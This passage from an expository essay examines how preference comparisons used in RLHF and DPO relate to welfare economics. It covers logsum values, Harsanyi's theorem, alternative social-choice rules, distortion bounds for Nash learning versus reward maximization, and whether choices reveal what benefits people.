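where E averages over the best policy's answers. The best attainable value is therefore a logsum too, with each answer weighted by its reference probability. In the earlier DPO example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1, the best policy's average score is 1.350 and its divergence is 0.323. The difference is 1.027, which is log Z.

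Nothing in this formula converts reward into money. Developers set the penalty strength β, which trades score against distance from the starting model. The score is measured in units of the noise in annotators' judgments. If training raises the best value from 1.0 to 1.5, a developer cannot work out what anyone would give up for the improvement.

Commuters also choose from their menu, so they benefit from a second option on days when the first does not suit them. A chatbot user usually gets one answer, which the policy draws at random. If the scores measure benefit, the user's expected benefit is the average score, and the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved.

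A logsum can also rise when nobody gains. Suppose the bus company paints half of its buses blue, and an analyst enters red and blue buses as separate options. At the original travel times, the logsum rises from −2.702 to −2.264, an apparent gain of $1.10 per trip, which is more than the gain from saving ten minutes. The error arises because the model gives the blue bus its own independent noise. A nested logit can correct this by putting both buses in one nest. The nest is worth λ log 2 more than a single bus, and λ shrinks to zero as the buses become identical.

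In policy training, a duplicate answer doesn't change the value if it takes part of the original's reference probability, since 0.1·exp(2) + 0.1·exp(2) equals 0.2·exp(2). But a developer who estimates the value by weighting every listed answer equally has the same problem as the commuter analyst. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the estimate is 1.31, and listing the best answer twice raises it to 1.53.

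### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding up gains across people requires a common unit, which logit utilities do not provide. If an analyst sets everyone's noise to the same size, a person whose judgments are half as noisy as another's will appear to care twice as much, as in the earlier comparison of specialists with crowd workers.

Aouad and colleagues make this inference when they equate people whose choices hardly vary with people who care most or are best informed. People can also choose consistently because they are practiced or follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer.

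Expressing a person's preferences in dollars cancels the noise scale, because it divides their weights by their weight on cost. But adding up dollar values across people favors richer people. If a richer commuter's weight on cost is −0.2 instead of −0.4, ten minutes are valued at $2.50 instead of $1.25, even though the time may be worth no more to that commuter in any other sense.

Health economists set a common unit by convention. Manski and Mullahy describe the quality-adjusted life year, a scale on which being dead is worth 0 and perfect health is worth 1. Researchers survey a population to find the average value of each state of health, and the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses the results to assess new treatments. The convention rests on an explicit value judgment that perfect health is worth the same to everyone. Reward modelers have no comparable fixed points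 for the quality of an answer.

### Harsanyi's argument for average utility

Researchers who want a policy to maximize average utility often appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Aouad and colleagues appeal to it, and so does *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries, and society's, follows expected utility. He also assumed Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. These assumptions imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

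Pareto indifference implies that social utility depends only on individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person a utility halfway between their utilities for those outcomes, and social utility must also be halfway between its values for the two. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities meets this condition for every lottery.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 and dividing that person's weight by 10 leaves society's ranking unchanged, so equal weights require a separate argument that everyone's utilities are already in the same unit. Amartya Sen objected that expected-utility numbers describe how people choose among lotteries and need not measure how well off they are. Reward models raise a further problem because annotators choose between texts, not lotteries, and the sizes of the utility differences come from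 assumptions about noise. A logit utility is therefore not automatically the kind of utility in the theorem.

Others reject the premise about society. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered an indivisible good that two people want equally. A society that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. John Rawls argued for judging a society by its worst-off member. According to Manski and Mullahy, economists have often objected that a few people with extreme utilities can dominate an average.

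### Alternatives to the average

Each alternative rule also needs some way to compare utilities across people, unless it uses only majority votes. The table shows whether rescaling one person's utilities can change which option a rule selects. Anonymous comparisons don't identify the level or the scale of any one person's utilities.

| Rule | Adding a constant to one person's utilities | Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number |
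|---|---|---|
| Highest average | No change | Can change the result |
| Highest product (Nash welfare) | Can change the result | No change |
| Best outcome for the worst-off, or at another quantile | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Smallest maximum regret | No change | Can change the result |
| Majority vote | No change | No change |

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* illustrates Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, by comparing two answers. One gives everybody a utility of 2, and the other gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favors the first. It requires a meaningful zero for each person but not a common unit.

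Manski and Mullahy propose ranking policies by a quantile of utility across the population. In the earlier example of a mild majority and an intense minority, an answer is worth 1 to 70 percent of people and −10 to the rest, and the alternative is worth zero to everyone. A planner who maximizes the median chooses the answer, because the median person gains 1. A planner who maximizes the 20th percentile rejects it. Neither decision depends on whether the minority loses 10 or 1,000. A planner who is more averse to inequality uses a lower quantile, and Rawls's rule is the limiting case.

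Quantile welfare is attractive mainly because it requires only ordinal utility, so applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities does not change the ranking. But the planner still has to know which people are worse off than others. And improvements that help only people above the chosen quantile do not raise an answer's rank unless the planner breaks ties with a second quantile.

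The minimax-regret rule for merging class policies minimizes the maximum loss across groups of people. Planners can also use minimax regret when they are unsure what utilities lie behind the choices. In the mild-majority example, 51.2 percent of choices favor the answer, which fits both an average utility of −2.3 and a population in which everyone values the answer at 0.05. If a policy gives the answer with probability p, its regret is 2.3p in the first case and 0.05(1 − p) in the second. The larger regret is smallest when p is about 2 percent. This calculation needs a limit on how bad the first case could be, and the comparisons do not provide one.

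Voting rules avoid comparing utilities by ignoring how strongly people feel. A common requirement is that a rule should rank the Condorcet winner first, meaning the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Ordinary reward fitting can fail this test because it ranks answers by Borda count. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this matters less in practice because developers usually collect only one judgment per pair. Each pair then has a clear winner in the data, and the paper shows that the reward model gives its highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

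However, the answer that wins in the data may not be the one that would win in the whole population. If 60 percent of people prefer an answer to each of two rivals, and one random person judges each pair, the answer wins both comparisons only 36 percent of the time. Taking the majority of several judgments per pair, as Xiao and colleagues also suggest, makes this error less likely.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The maximal lotteries rule handles this by picking an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat this one on average. Here it gives each answer a probability of one third.

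### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Even if average utility is the right goal, comparisons may not contain enough information to reach it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks x over y with probability σ( k·(u(x) − u(y)) ), so k is the largest possible utility gap in units of noise.

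If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

however many people take part. To see why, let k be 5 and suppose that about 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special answer, but its choices cannot become much more lopsided than that. The majority's slight preference the other way is enough to make every comparison split 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the data give no clue which answer it is. With many answers, a method will almost certainly miss it.

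D is the ratio of the logistic curve's slope at small gaps, where it is steepest, to its average slope out to the largest gap, which is lower. If the curve were a straight line, the ratio would be 1 and the comparisons would reveal average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which extends maximal lotteries to language models, achieves this best possible bound. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half of the time. Even the policy with the highest average utility does not beat it more often than that, so its average utility cannot be too far below the highest. For ordinary reward maximization without a limit on drift, they prove only that the distortion is at most D squared and that it grows at least in proportion to k, about twice as fast as D.

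| k | Choice probability at the largest gap | Best possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for reward maximization without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss is small if even the clearest comparisons are fairly noisy. But when drift is limited, the distortion of reward maximization can grow exponentially in k, and DPO has the same distortion. The bound for Nash learning is still D.

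The proof of the exponential result uses three answers, a, b and c. Let k be 10, and suppose that nearly everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while one person in 5,000 values only b, at 1. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. If almost all comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never produces c, so the drift limit rules c out. Training then moves the policy toward b, even though a's average utility is 500 times b's.

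The reward model makes this mistake only if c appears in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as a. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether distortion can still grow exponentially when the compared answers come from the reference policy, as they often do. Distortion can be unbounded if developers choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues warn that this could affect Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

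These bounds describe worst cases, so they do not show that Nash learning would do better on a typical population. They also rely on assumptions about how to compare different people's utilities. Everyone has the same range of possible utilities and the same k, and the ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to all utilities in the 50–50 example would raise the averages to 1.20 and 1.08 and lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1.

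In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the result to policies that take a user's group memberships as input. Their method achieves the bound D for every group at once, even when the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per person. Groups whose members share a favorite answer can have a distortion close to 1, much better than the bound.

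They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings both to simulate comparisons and to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. This test treats one person's 8 out of 10 as equal to another's, an assumption Bradley wanted to avoid when he chose comparisons over scores in the 1950s.

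### Limits on who loses

Average utility can rise while some people lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to control this, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They summarize a policy by its impact, which is how much more of each feature it delivers than a policy that picks between two answers at random. A person's gain is the impact on each feature multiplied by that person's weight on it, summed over all features.

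The two earlier groups are equal in size. One has a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on humor, and the other has weights of 0 and 1. The policy chooses between a detailed answer and a funny one, which differ by one unit on each feature. Always giving the detailed answer has an impact of 0.5 on detail and −0.5 on humor. The first group gains 1.5 and the second loses 0.5, for an average gain of 0.5. If the developer allows nobody to lose more than 0.1, the policy can give the detailed answer at most 60 percent of the time, and the first group then gains 0.3.

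Gains are linear in the impact and the possible impacts form a convex set, so a developer can use standard optimization methods to maximize average utility under many such limits. Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. One is random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of a randomly chosen person. A single policy can reproduce the average impact of random dictatorship.

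The method starts from everyone's weights, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave others to estimate. If the second group chose four times as consistently but the analyst assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, the group's estimated loss from the detailed answer would be 2 instead of 0.5, and the funny answer would appear to have the higher average utility.

### Whether choices show what is good for the chooser

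All of these rules take choices, or utilities inferred from them, as evidence of what benefits people. Annotators complicate this assumption because they usually judge answers meant for someone else. An annotator who prefers one piece of medical advice to another reveals an opinion about the advice but doesn't have to live with the result. Economists disagree about how much people's choices show about their welfare even when they choose for themselves.

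In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel considered people whose choices depend on circumstances that should not matter, such as the order of the options. They proposed that one option is better than another for a person only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. These rankings cannot be circular, but they are often incomplete. If an annotator picks the longer answer when reading quickly and the shorter one when reading carefully, the rule does not rank the two.

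Bernheim and Rangel allowed an analyst to disregard some choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. They gave the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping into the road isn't evidence that these visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, a developer might disregard an annotator's preference for a confident but false answer if the annotator changes their mind after seeing a fact-check.

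Their rule is hard to combine with a logit model, which gives every option some chance of being chosen. With enough repetitions, an annotator would pick each answer in any pair at least once, so the rule would not rank either answer above the other.

Some critics think the analyst needs a theory of how people make mistakes. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant (2012) treat the preferences people display as distorted versions of an underlying preference, and try to recover it by assuming a particular process, such as small errors in judging the options. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti also argue for modeling the decision process. A logit whose noise consists of mistakes is a theory of this kind, and it would let a developer rank answers that an annotator sometimes confuses. But a wrong theory can fit the choices just as well. The faster bus was worth $0.76 or $0.89 depending on whether the noise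 was unseen benefit or error, and the commuters' choices were not enough to tell which it was.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden rejects the search for underlying preferences. He argues that people may have no consistent preferences beneath their choices, and that economists should value people's opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. By that standard, a chatbot that lets users choose among several answers, or change its style, gives them something of value even if a reward model could have predicted what they usually choose.
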